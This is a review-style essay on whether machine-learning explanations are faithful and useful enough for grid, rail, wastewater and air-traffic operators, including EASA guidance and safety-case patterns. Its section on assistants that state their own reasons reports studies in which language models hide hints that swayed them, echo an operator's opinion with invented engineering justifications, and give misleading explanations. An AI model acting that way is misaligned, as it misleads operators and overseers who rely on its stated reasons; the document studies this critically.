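Some measures of faithfulness are much too easy to satisfy. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which covers energy systems, scores SHAP by how closely the shares add up to the model's output. Sarpong and Commey point out that exact Shapley shares always pass this kind of check. The pump's shares would get a perfect score even though they put the benefit of normal temperature at 0.35, when normal temperature would lower the network's estimate by 0.5. A stricter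 measure uses the explanation to predict the effects of many specific changes and averages the squared errors. The energy study also checked stability by recalculating the shares after small changes to the input. The shares were steady for its fault detectors but much less so for its energy network.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations across pairs of models that predict almost equally well. In one test, the explanations failed to track how the models responded to changed inputs in about 14 percent of the pairs to which the test applied. The rate was similar for LIME and SHAP. The study concludes that both methods usually identify the most important inputs. That is a fair reading, but that error rate would be high for an operator who has time to check only one explanation.

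### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran six explanation methods on the same predictions. For a neural network with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings in several cases, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse for text, which has many more inputs, and for more complex models. But on photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the regions almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.9.

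The team also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. In 86 percent of responses to a separate survey, people either resolved a disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A dispatcher with five minutes is unlikely to do better than these specialists in explaining models.

Even with the same explanation method, the way input data is represented can change the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped ages into bands for classifiers that use a person's age. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of cases. But depending on the setting, between 45 and 94 percent of cases kept the same predicted class while their SHAP explanation changed considerably. LIME's results varied more from one run to the next. A utility that stores temperatures in steps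 of five degrees to save space could have the same problem without noticing, because its alarms would look normal.

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement comes from the methods' assumptions rather than from the model. "Which explanation is correct?" is then usually the wrong question, and researchers should instead report the comparison point, the treatment of missing inputs and the other choices behind each result. The pump example supports their view, since 0.35 and 0.5 are correct answers to different questions about temperature. Their view helps an engineer who can choose the question before looking at the result, but it does little for an operator who sees a bar chart with no indication of which question it answers.

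### A grid controller copied into a tree

Distillation approximates the whole model with a simpler one, rather than explaining a single output. Engineers run the complex model, called the teacher, on many cases, record its outputs and train the simpler model, called the student, to reproduce them. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) applies this method to a neural network that relieves overloaded lines by switching connections in substations.

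Their simulated grid has 14 substations and 20 lines, and allows 219 actions. The teacher learned by reinforcement learning over 200,000 steps. The researchers then collected situations in which at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit, and sampled three actions for each from the teacher's probabilities. They trained a decision tree on these samples, with at most 100 leaves, the end points where the tree gives an action. The whole tree contains 99 questions, but a person has to answer at most 18 of them to reach an action.

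In 78.3 percent of test situations the tree chose the action the teacher rated highest, and in 99.9 percent it chose one of the teacher's top three. This agreement was easier to reach than the 219 available actions suggest, because the teacher mostly chose from a few of them. A single leaf near the top of the tree covers almost 90 percent of the recorded examples and always recommends the same rearrangement of one substation.

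The researchers then let each controller run the grid for 100 episodes of up to three weeks, none of which they had used in training. The results were surprising:

| Controller | Agreement with the teacher's first choice | Episodes survived to the end |
|---|---|---|
| No switching at all | – | 3 of 100 |
| Neural network (teacher) | – | 37 of 100 |
| Tree with 100 leaves | 78.3% | 59 of 100 |
| Forest of 100 larger trees | 63.3% | 59 of 100 |

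The gap of 22 episodes is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of episodes. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the teacher hadn't finished learning and still picked some actions partly at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same situation. The tree also learned only from stressed situations, where decisions matter. A better-trained teacher might well close the gap, so the result doesn't show that trees control grids better than networks.

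The tree can also complete an episode despite doing something dangerous. In one completed episode, it briefly drove a line to more than 120 percent of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, but an operator might not, and the tree's high overall score does not show that the overload occurred.

The researchers tested which inputs each controller relied on by shuffling one input at a time and measuring how much the decisions changed. The teacher relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. This measure is unreliable for correlated inputs, and these inputs are correlated because switching changes line loadings, so the difference may be exaggerated. However, the tree's own structure also suggests that it relied mainly on connections, which account for 14 of its 20 most important inputs, compared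 with only two for line loadings.

The tree is a poor explanation of the network. It disagrees with the network's first choice in more than one situation in five, and even where the two agree, they may do so for different reasons. Suppose a utility ran the network and showed operators the tree. An operator might read that the software recommended switching a substation because a line was on busbar 2, when the network had reacted to an overload elsewhere. If that overload then disappeared, the operator would expect the recommendation to stay the same, but the network might withdraw it.

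The tree is much more attractive as a replacement for the network, because the questions an engineer reads then decide the action. How closely it matches the network no longer matters. The forest also shows this, since it copied the network less accurately but survived just as many episodes. Training a network first and deploying the tree is compatible with Rudin's preference for transparent models, because the network only supplies training examples.

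The tree itself would still have to be shown to be safe. Rules about connections may fail when the same arrangement occurs with different loads, and a 14-substation grid is tiny compared with a national one. Dmitruka and Freivalds call the tree a candidate for decision support and say that a real deployment would need independent safety checks.

### Explanations in rail, water and outage prediction

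Railways already use post-hoc explanations in production. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé et al., 2026), written mostly by engineers and data scientists at the train manufacturer Alstom, mentions systems that recognise trackside signals and classify wheel damage from photographs. Engineers use the explanations to find faults in the models, to validate them and to investigate incidents. In all three uses they can take their time and compare many cases, so an occasional bad explanation does relatively little harm.

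Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are much more cautious about safety functions, and report that railways don't currently use AI for them. They describe post-hoc explanations as "a representation of the model's reasoning, not the reality". Their example is a model that uses nine inputs to predict whether a passenger will take an express or a local train. The inputs are probably correlated, and if so, SHAP may misrepresent how the model decides. For now, they think the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation is to use a model that people can read directly. They also observe that research has concentrated on images, although tables and sensor records are very important in rail.

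Norway's largest wastewater plant, Veas, illustrates the consequences an inaccurate explanation could have. The plant removes nitrogen from water before releasing it into the Oslofjord, by feeding methanol to bacteria that convert dissolved nitrate into nitrogen gas. In *Machine learning in wastewater treatment*, Bøhn, Eidnes and Jonassen (2024) trained several models on five and a half months of data from a pilot reactor to estimate how much nitrate remained. The inputs included water temperature, incoming nitrate, oxygen and the methanol dose.

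The test data came from the last fifth of the period, when the water temperature had shifted with the season. One neural network had the lowest squared error on the validation data, 1.96, but its error rose to 6.80 on the test data. A linear model's error rose only from 4.18 to 4.25. Another network had the lowest test error, 2.82, so simpler models weren't always better. Still, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first network would have described relationships that no longer held. A faithful explanation describes the model accurately, but plant operators also need to know whether the model is right about the reactor.

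*Explanations for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure* (2025), a position paper on the Veas project, argues that explanations should be targeted and lead to action, and discusses the consequences of inaccurate ones. Suppose an explanation attributes high nitrate to too little methanol when the real cause is cold water slowing the bacteria. An operator who trusted it might add methanol, which would have little effect on the nitrate, waste money and add organic carbon that the plant must then remove. This risk is hypothetical so far. The project runs until 2028, and *FAITH*, a description of it by the research institute SINTEF, says that the models will enter controlled field trials only when they are mature enough.

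Baembitov, Karmacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of the ML-Based State of Risk Predictions for the Electric Grid*, use "interpretability" to mean whether people can tell what to do with a prediction. They trained models to forecast outages using outage and weather records from a real grid in Texas, and scored them with F1, which is 1 when a model predicts every outage without a false alarm. The score was 1.00 for the whole territory over 11 hours, but 0.003 when they divided the territory into 86 areas and predicted one hour at a time.

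The perfect score is less useful than it looks because outages are common over a large area and a long period, so a correct warning doesn't help a crew decide where to go. The detailed forecast gives a location but is almost always wrong. Attribution methods can't fix either problem. A list of the inputs behind the warning might help an engineer improve the model, but the crew would still need a useful forecast.

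### Assistants that state their own reasons

Language models seem to offer an easier kind of explanation, because an operator can ask one why it recommends an action and get an answer in ordinary sentences. The energy framework described above uses a language model only to turn SHAP results into prose. Its readers depend on the SHAP shares being faithful and on the prose matching them. When a language model explains its own recommendation, readers have no separate shares to compare the prose with.

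Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is readable, but the answer may not depend on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and that the reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links how much the written steps affect the answer to how difficult the task is. If this pattern also holds in control rooms, the reasons models give for routine recommendations may be the least informative.

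Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful explanation should have mentioned the hint. The models mentioned it in about 70 percent of the 10,276 such cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent.

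Models acknowledged the hint in 53.9 percent of cases when it was an expert's supposed opinion, and in 35.5 percent when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before. An operator who types "I think we should open the switch at the north substation, do you agree?" could therefore get their own opinion back, justified with engineering reasons.

Young also used a rougher keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final answer. Hints appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. Answers are shorter, which may explain part of the gap, but an operator who sees only the answer would still usually see no mention of the hint.

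The exact percentages are uncertain. Judging the same responses a second way raised the average from about 70 to 83 percent. Young reported 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, while Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 39 percent for it and 25 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made models more likely to mention them.

The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models for yes-or-no decisions, for example whether a patient has heart disease, along with an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is

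(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so an explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 84 percent scores 0.04 / 0.20, or 20 percent of the possible improvement.

Every model's explanations helped observers predict its behavior, with scores from 11 to 37 percent. They helped more than explanations written by other models that had made the same decision, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

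These findings are compatible with Young's, because Mayne and colleagues measured how useful explanations are across ordinary cases, whereas Young looked only at cases where something had pushed the model towards a different answer. An engineer who reviews a thousand recommendations from an assistant could learn a good deal from its stated reasons, even if one in fifteen explanations is badly misleading. But a dispatcher deciding whether to open a switch has only one recommendation, and can't tell from the text whether the reasons given for it are misleading.

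## Understandable enough for whom, and for which decision

The engineer and the dispatcher need different things from the same assistant. Whether a model is interpretable enough depends on who is using it, which decision they are making and how much time they have.

Projects with similar software can have very different needs. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one that can't tolerate an accident at all, so people must be able to predict the model's behaviour in advance. Good records might satisfy the legal inquiry, but they wouldn't prevent an accident.

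### Four people and one switching action

Suppose software recommends opening the switch between two busbars in a substation. The dispatcher agrees, and 15 minutes later a line fails and part of a city loses power.

In the earlier example with two busbars, the dispatcher had to decide whether the recommendation was right for the grid at that moment. This depended on whether reserves on the city's side could replace 75 megawatts. A dispatcher who could see that the software hadn't considered reserves would have known to check them, without understanding anything else about the model.

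The developer needs to know whether the mistake belongs to a pattern, such as recommending open switches too readily on sunny days. Ward and Habli (2020) point out in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* that developers mostly need a global account, which covers the model as a whole, while users need local accounts of individual decisions. Developers can use what they learn to fill gaps in the training data, choose between models and find weak spots during testing.

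A certifier decides, on behalf of a regulator or the utility, whether the software may go into service. No test can cover every state of a grid, so the certifier has to judge how the model will behave in untested cases. That requires evidence about how inputs affect outputs across the whole operating domain, the declared range of conditions within which developers have shown the system to work. An explanation of a single recommendation provides little of this evidence.

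An accident investigator may have months to work, but can study only what somebody saved: the readings the software received, the version that was running, its recommendation, and what the dispatcher saw and did. If the utility didn't record the readings, no explanation method can recover them. The expert Wilden quotes thought few utilities could trace an AI system's actions afterwards, so this problem would probably be common.

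One explanation rarely serves all four people. A developer or certifier can spend days studying the decision tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled from a grid controller. A dispatcher who took three seconds per question would need 54 seconds to follow its longest path, which has 18 questions.

### The York safety-case pattern

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Ward and Habli wrote a reusable template for the part of the argument that deals with interpretability. The main claim is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and the developer has to fill in which model, what kind of interpretability and what context. Three further claims support it:

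- **Right method.** The method provides the kind of understanding that the main claim promises, and it is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context.** The explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the setting where they work.
- **Right format.** The audience can understand the explanation as presented.

The main claim fails if any of these fails. A perfectly faithful bar chart is no use to a dispatcher if only the developers have the program that draws it. Developers write a preliminary version of the argument while preparing the data, interim versions during training and testing, and an operational version when the model goes into use.

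Ward and Habli illustrate the pattern with DeepMind's system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels. Nobody can interpret the inner workings of either network, but clinicians can follow the system's steps because they also identify the tissues before they diagnose. In the template, the kind of interpretability is therefore transparency of the system's overall logic, and the audience is the retinal clinicians, who see the map alongside every diagnosis.

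The map is useful because a clinician can compare it with the scan and distrust the diagnosis if the map is wrong. But when the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician cannot see how the system got from one to the other. Ward and Habli treat the method as faithful by definition because the system does take these steps in this order, but that faithfulness covers less than a clinician might assume. They also infer, without testing this, that clinicians understand the system because it resembles clinical practice, and they acknowledge that practitioners still have to evaluate the pattern itself.

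A grid tool could provide a similar intermediate result if it forecast the load on each line before recommending a switching action, because a dispatcher could compare the forecast with the output of other tools. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a case study in which explainability is the goal of the assurance argument.

### Three ways to test interpretability

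The York pattern shows where a safety case needs evidence but does not supply that evidence. Ward and Habli refer developers to a classification from *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), in which the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted interpretability tests by who takes part and what the participants do.

In an application-grounded test, experts perform the real task or something very close to it. Dispatchers might work through overloads in a control-room simulator, some with explanations and some without, while researchers compare their decisions. A human-grounded test uses a simpler task that people without special training can do, such as predicting a model's output from its explanation. The multiple-choice questions about formulas described in the section on readable models are an example. A functionally grounded test involves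 no people and measures a stand-in for understanding, such as the number of questions in a decision tree.

Counting the questions in a decision tree takes almost no effort and gives the same answer every time. But the count is only informative if earlier experiments have shown that people understand shorter trees better, and it doesn't measure whether a dispatcher would notice a missing reserve. A study with students may not settle that either, since students don't know the grid and face no consequences if they take too long. A simple prediction task may be close enough to the real work for a developer's needs, but a test in the simulator is much more convincing for an operator's needs.

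An explanation could improve decisions in a simulator merely because it made dispatchers pause and look again. That might be enough for a utility that only wants better decisions, but a certifier who uses the same explanation to predict how the model will behave elsewhere also needs tests of its faithfulness to the model.

### When an explanation is worth reading

A simulator test can also show whether an explanation is worth an operator's time. Suppose 5 percent of a system's recommendations are wrong. Following a wrong one costs 100, in whatever unit the utility prefers, and rejecting a right one costs 5 because the operator must use a more expensive remedy. Rejecting a wrong one costs nothing. An operator who follows every recommendation loses an average of

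0.05 × 100 = 5

per recommendation. Now add an explanation that exposes half of the wrong recommendations but also leads the operator to reject 10 percent of the right ones. The expected loss becomes

0.05 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 + 0.475 = 2.975

The explanation therefore saves about 2 per recommendation. If the time, attention and delay involved in reading it outweigh that saving, the operator would do better to follow the recommendations without reading it.

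More generally, let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, C the cost of following a wrong one and R the cost of rejecting a right one. If the explanation exposes a share d of the wrong ones and causes the operator to reject a share f of the right ones, it is worth reading when

p × d × C − (1 − p) × f × R > cost of reading

An operator could also ignore the system and reject everything, which costs 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, slightly less than following everything. Without explanations, the utility in this example would do better to switch the software off. With explanations, it saves about 1.8 compared with having no software, not counting the time spent reading them.

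The deadline matters because reading delays the decision. Suppose reading takes a minute, missing the deadline causes a loss of 100 units, and the extra minute makes missing it three percentage points more likely. Reading then adds an expected loss of 3 units, which is more than the loss it prevents. For someone planning tomorrow's outages, the same minute of delay does almost no harm.

An explanation's value also depends on the operator's skill. If an experienced dispatcher would catch 40 percent of the wrong recommendations without any explanation, and would reject 10 percent of the right ones either way, the explanation saves only 0.5. An explanation that looks equally convincing whether the recommendation is right or wrong is even less useful. If it leads the operator to reject 10 percent of right and wrong recommendations alike, it saves 0.025, no more than rejecting one recommendation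 in ten at random.

Operators have less need for explanations of single outputs when the model is more reliable. If only 1 percent of the recommendations are wrong, the original explanation saves only 0.5 − 0.495 = 0.005. But if following a wrong recommendation could black out a region at a cost of 1,000, the same explanation would save about 4.5 even at that error rate. To decide whether operators need explanations, the utility therefore has to know what the errors cost as well as the model's average accuracy.

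A study that is far too slow for a dispatcher can still be worthwhile for a developer, who needs to do it only once. Suppose an error costs 100, and a review of the whole model costs 1,000 and leads to a correction that lowers the error rate from 5 to 4 percent. If operators follow every recommendation, the correction saves an average of 1 per recommendation, so the review recovers its cost after 1,000 recommendations.

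### EASA's levels of AI

Aviation has the most detailed written requirements for explanations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set them out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance for developers who will seek approval, and EASA can use it in individual approval projects until binding rules exist.

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It separates what end users such as pilots and controllers need during operation from what is needed by developers, certifiers and investigators, who want a detailed view of the model's inner workings. That view could be useless to a pilot.

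How much the end user needs depends on the system's level of authority:

| Level | What the system does | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the information a person works with | Nothing beyond existing rules for displays |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Enough to support that choice |
| 2A | Carries out assigned tasks under a person's oversight | Enough to cooperate, with feedback on what it has done |
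| 2B | Works jointly with a person and adjusts the plan | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | Decides and acts, though a person can override it | Enough to judge when to override |
| 3B | Decides and acts without an end user | None |

At Level 1 the person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2 the system may also act automatically, as long as a person oversees it and can intervene. Some Level 2 systems are autonomous in the sense used here, because their output takes effect before anyone approves it. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0 for automated information that has no link to decisions.

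EASA requires explanations for end users starting at Level 1B because that is where the person's work changes. One of its Level 1A examples is a tool that warns controllers of conflicts between aircraft and uses machine learning to predict climbs more accurately. Controllers use the tool as they did before, so EASA relies on the existing rules for displays. A Level 1B assistant might recommend a diversion route. The pilot has to accept or reject the route, and needs some idea of why the software chose it to decide sensibly.

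This boundary is reasonable but depends on how people use the output. A map of outage risk is Level 1A information as long as a planner consults it alongside other evidence. If crews start going wherever the map is red, it works like a recommendation, even though the software hasn't changed. A wrong climb prediction can also lead a controller to give a dangerous instruction. At Level 1A, testing and existing rules protect against this, and the controller gets no new explanation.

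Developers, certifiers and investigators need explanations at every level, including 3B. The developer has to list these groups, describe what each one needs and document the methods that will provide it. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour.

EASA also admits that developers may not always be able to open the black box and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. For now, it won't accept machine-learning components at the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft equipment. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Its position is close to Rudin's, whereas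 EASA, like Ward and Habli, asks how much understanding is sufficient.

### The five attributes of an explanation

EASA divides explainability for end users into five attributes, each with one or more numbered objectives. Understandability means that the explanation is clear and unambiguous, so that users perceive it correctly and can act on it during their task.

**Relevance** means that users can judge from the explanation whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that the explanation might include the goal, the assumptions behind the training, the usual reasoning and the weight of each factor, the circumstances considered, any trade-offs, and the sources of data. Sources matter because, for example, two pilots may have weather reports that disagree.

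**Level of abstraction** is the amount of detail in an explanation. EASA recommends less detail for experts than for novices, and less when time is short. It also expects users who trust a system to accept less detail. Giving these users less detail saves time if their trust is justified, but it is risky because operators who trust a bad model too much are the ones who need a chance to discover its faults. A better rule would tie the amount of detail to the system's measured error rate and how much harm its errors could do.

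**Timeliness** covers when the explanation arrives. If a system is about to lower an aircraft's landing gear, the crew should know beforehand because it will change how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time during an emergency, so that explanation can come afterwards or on request. Users who learned in training how the system works can often supply the reasons themselves. EASA calls this latent explainability.

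EASA's guidance is least developed on **validity**. Under Objective EXP-17, the developer should ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA doesn't suggest how to comply. Validity presumably means something close to faithfulness, the property that post-hoc explanations most often lack.

### Confidence indications and records for investigators

Under the guidance's objective EXP-04, a system should also be able to indicate its confidence in an output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty. Under other objectives, it should check that this confidence stays within specified limits and that its inputs remain inside the operating domain. EASA treats the results of these checks as a possible part of the explanation and expects users' training to cover what to do when a check fails. Such training is sensible, because a reported confidence of 62 percent is of little use to a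 controller who has no procedure for responding to it. However, EXP-04 doesn't itself require calibration, so a system could meet its wording while regularly overstating its confidence.

For people who examine a system after the event, EXP-09 requires developers to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain its behaviour and its interactions with users. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue while it runs. The airline or air traffic service can use the records to monitor safety in daily operation, and the developer can use them to check whether inputs have drifted from the conditions assumed during development.

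Accident investigators need more, because they must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, find unexpected behaviour, and identify moments when communication between the person and the system broke down. This may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. An airborne system needs memory that can survive a crash and hold the data for long periods without power. Investigators also need tools that convert the data into a form people can read.

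These records make it possible to explain a neural network, though they don't explain it themselves. An investigator who has the original inputs and the same version of the model can run the case again, change one reading at a time and see when the recommendation changes. A utility could adopt this requirement without waiting for better explanation methods.

### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes them as a set of detailed specifications that responds to the EU AI Act. According to the terms of reference for the rules, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work builds on Issue 02, so the drafters started from the five attributes.

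The proposal keeps the main structure. According to Halldale, EASA says it classifies systems by their authority, initially limits how critical their functions can be, and treats explanations for operators as a key element. The biggest change is legal, since requirements that were guidance would become part of a regulatory framework for all of aviation. The proposal also rules out models that keep learning in service. Developers would have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a documented process. This helps investigators, because a model that had changed since an accident might no longer make the same recommendation.

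Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date, but EASA had not issued it by September. So an air traffic service that buys a recommendation tool now has a detailed idea of what EASA wants, but no final rule for its own field.

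In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning. Issue 02 had left reinforcement learning for a later update, although developers use it to train both air traffic agents and the grid controllers described earlier.

### Thirty seconds and an hour

The five attributes lead to very different explanations depending on the time available. For example, a controller might have 30 seconds to respond when software recommends turning one of two converging aircraft, while a supervisor might have an hour to decide whether to split a block of airspace that afternoon.

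Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots get 7.5 nautical miles closer in 30 seconds. If the controller spends half of that time reading, they are almost four miles closer before she has spoken to a pilot. She can use a display that highlights the other aircraft and shows how close the two will come. A list of 20 inputs with their Shapley shares would be too detailed to read in time, even if it appeared immediately.

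A little relevant information can be enough to expose a mistake. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched software manage a simulated sector while a display showed which aircraft it classed as relevant. They saw that it treated one aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots as a risk. At that speed, the faster aircraft needs 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles. The controllers could tell that the software was too cautious without knowing how it had calculated the risk.

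The format should also be familiar. Controllers traditionally note each flight's details and their plan for it on paper strips. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies EASA's objectives to software for British airspace, suggests showing the software's plans as similar strips.

The controller can't check validity in 30 seconds, so she has to rely on her training and on tests that the developer and certifier carried out earlier. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) divides the work this way. It proposes displaying the software's plans and choices in detail during training and validation, but suggests that so much detail would burden controllers in routine operations.

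The supervisor has an hour and can use a much fuller explanation than the controller, who has 30 seconds and for whom highlighting the busy airspace would be enough. The supervisor's explanation might cover the traffic forecast, the age of the weather data, the expected workload and the reason for preferring 15:00 to 15:30. The supervisor can also ask for more detail and partly test whether the explanation is correct. For example, if it attributes the split to a forecast thunderstorm, the supervisor can remove the storm from the inputs and see whether the recommendation changes.

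### Can anyone measure these attributes?

The attributes' main weakness is that a developer and a certifier could disagree about whether an explanation is "clear" or "relevant" and have no agreed way to settle it. EASA recognises that explainability has to be put into practical terms before anyone can assess it, and presents the attributes as an initial set. But its suggested means of meeting the relevance objective begins by repeating the objective almost word for word. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, makes a related complaint about EASA's concept of an operating domain for AI components, saying that developers have objectives to meet but no regulatory guidance on which tools and methods to use.

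The expected-loss test suggests a partial solution, which is to measure how explanations affect decisions. Suppose controllers judge 1,000 recommendations in a simulator, 50 of them wrong, and the explanations expose 25 of the 50. The true share of wrong recommendations exposed could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 64 percent. With the losses used earlier, and if controllers still reject 10 percent of right recommendations, the explanations could reduce expected loss by 1.3 to 2.7 per recommendation. If reading an explanation adds a loss of 2, the trial hasn't shown whether the explanations are worthwhile.

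At 30 seconds each, the 1,000 decisions take a little over eight hours, so ten controllers could finish them in less than an hour. If a supervisor needs an hour per decision, the same trial would take 1,000 hours. Researchers could shorten it by including more wrong recommendations, but people who constantly see mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Explanations for slower decisions have the most room for detail, but they also take the longest to test properly.

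Better decisions also wouldn't prove that an explanation is valid. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* proposes to establish validity by having people assess the software's planning. An assessor can judge whether a plan makes sense, but the software might not follow that plan. A simple additional test for plans is to compare the strips with the instructions the software later gives. Reasons are harder to test because they leave no comparable record.

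In some cases, checking the output makes it less important to measure the explanation. EASA's conference paper takes this approach to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a standard that rises with the risk.

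## Recommendations that operators can check for themselves

Operators can check a model's output without understanding the model, and EASA suggests checking outputs for the tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A grid operator, for example, can run a proposed switching plan through a simulator to see whether every line stays within its limits. Someone who has read all 99 questions in the grid-control tree knows why it recommends an action, but not whether the grid will be secure afterwards.

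### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation benefits people who decide with a model's advice only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. The paper's standard is demanding, because the person and the model together must do better than either would alone.

Their main example is a maze. If a model outputs only that a route exists from the entrance to the exit, a person must either believe it or solve the maze. If the model also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall. Similarly, for many hard computing problems, finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

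A model that is often wrong can still be useful if people can easily check its output. Suppose a model labels images correctly only 10 percent of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone can accept the model's correct labels and label the rest themselves, for an overall accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent.

Feature attributions rarely let operators check a recommendation for themselves. The reasons behind a recommendation can be sensible or bad whether or not it is correct, and an operator who spots a bad reason still has to solve the problem from the beginning.

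Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five results where it did, the person and model together outperformed either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but a recommendation with a confidence score and no explanation was enough to produce it. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, and five successes are few.

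Fok and Weld also conclude that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. If a program found the exit of a maze by one method and drew the route by another, the drawing would not show how the program searched, but it would be just as easy to check. The weights of a 500-term demand forecast are perfectly faithful, but an operator with one minute can't use them to check the forecast. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can still help people debug a model, audit it or learn what it can do.

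Topology control resembles the maze because searching for a switching plan is slow and testing one is fast. A drawn route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Likewise, if software reports that no switching plan will relieve an overload, simulating a few failed plans won't confirm it. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. A route to one exit doesn't answer this, but they expect that the shortest routes to all three would. Similarly, an operator who simulates one plan learns whether it works, but not whether a simpler plan would.

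### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that decision-support software should help people compare options instead of defending one. Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always names one option as the best and argues for it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what the other person has in mind, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

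Most explainable systems recommend an option and then justify it. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the software may narrow down the options but doesn't have to recommend one, and the person chooses which to examine. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions reduces seven possible diagnoses to three and lists the signs for and against each.

Miller's main reason is that a single recommendation encourages people to fixate on it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept every option open did not do much better. Trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. An explanation that only supports the software's choice gives operators little help in finding evidence against it.

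Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal using weight of evidence, the logarithm of how many times more likely an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a certain vibration occurs in 60 percent of pumps with a bad bearing and 15 percent of other pumps. The ratio is 4, so the weight is ln 4, or about +1.4. A cool casing that occurs in 20 percent of pumps with a bad bearing and 80 percent of others has a weight of about −1.4. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, their weights add up to zero, so seeing both leaves the probability of a bad bearing unchanged.

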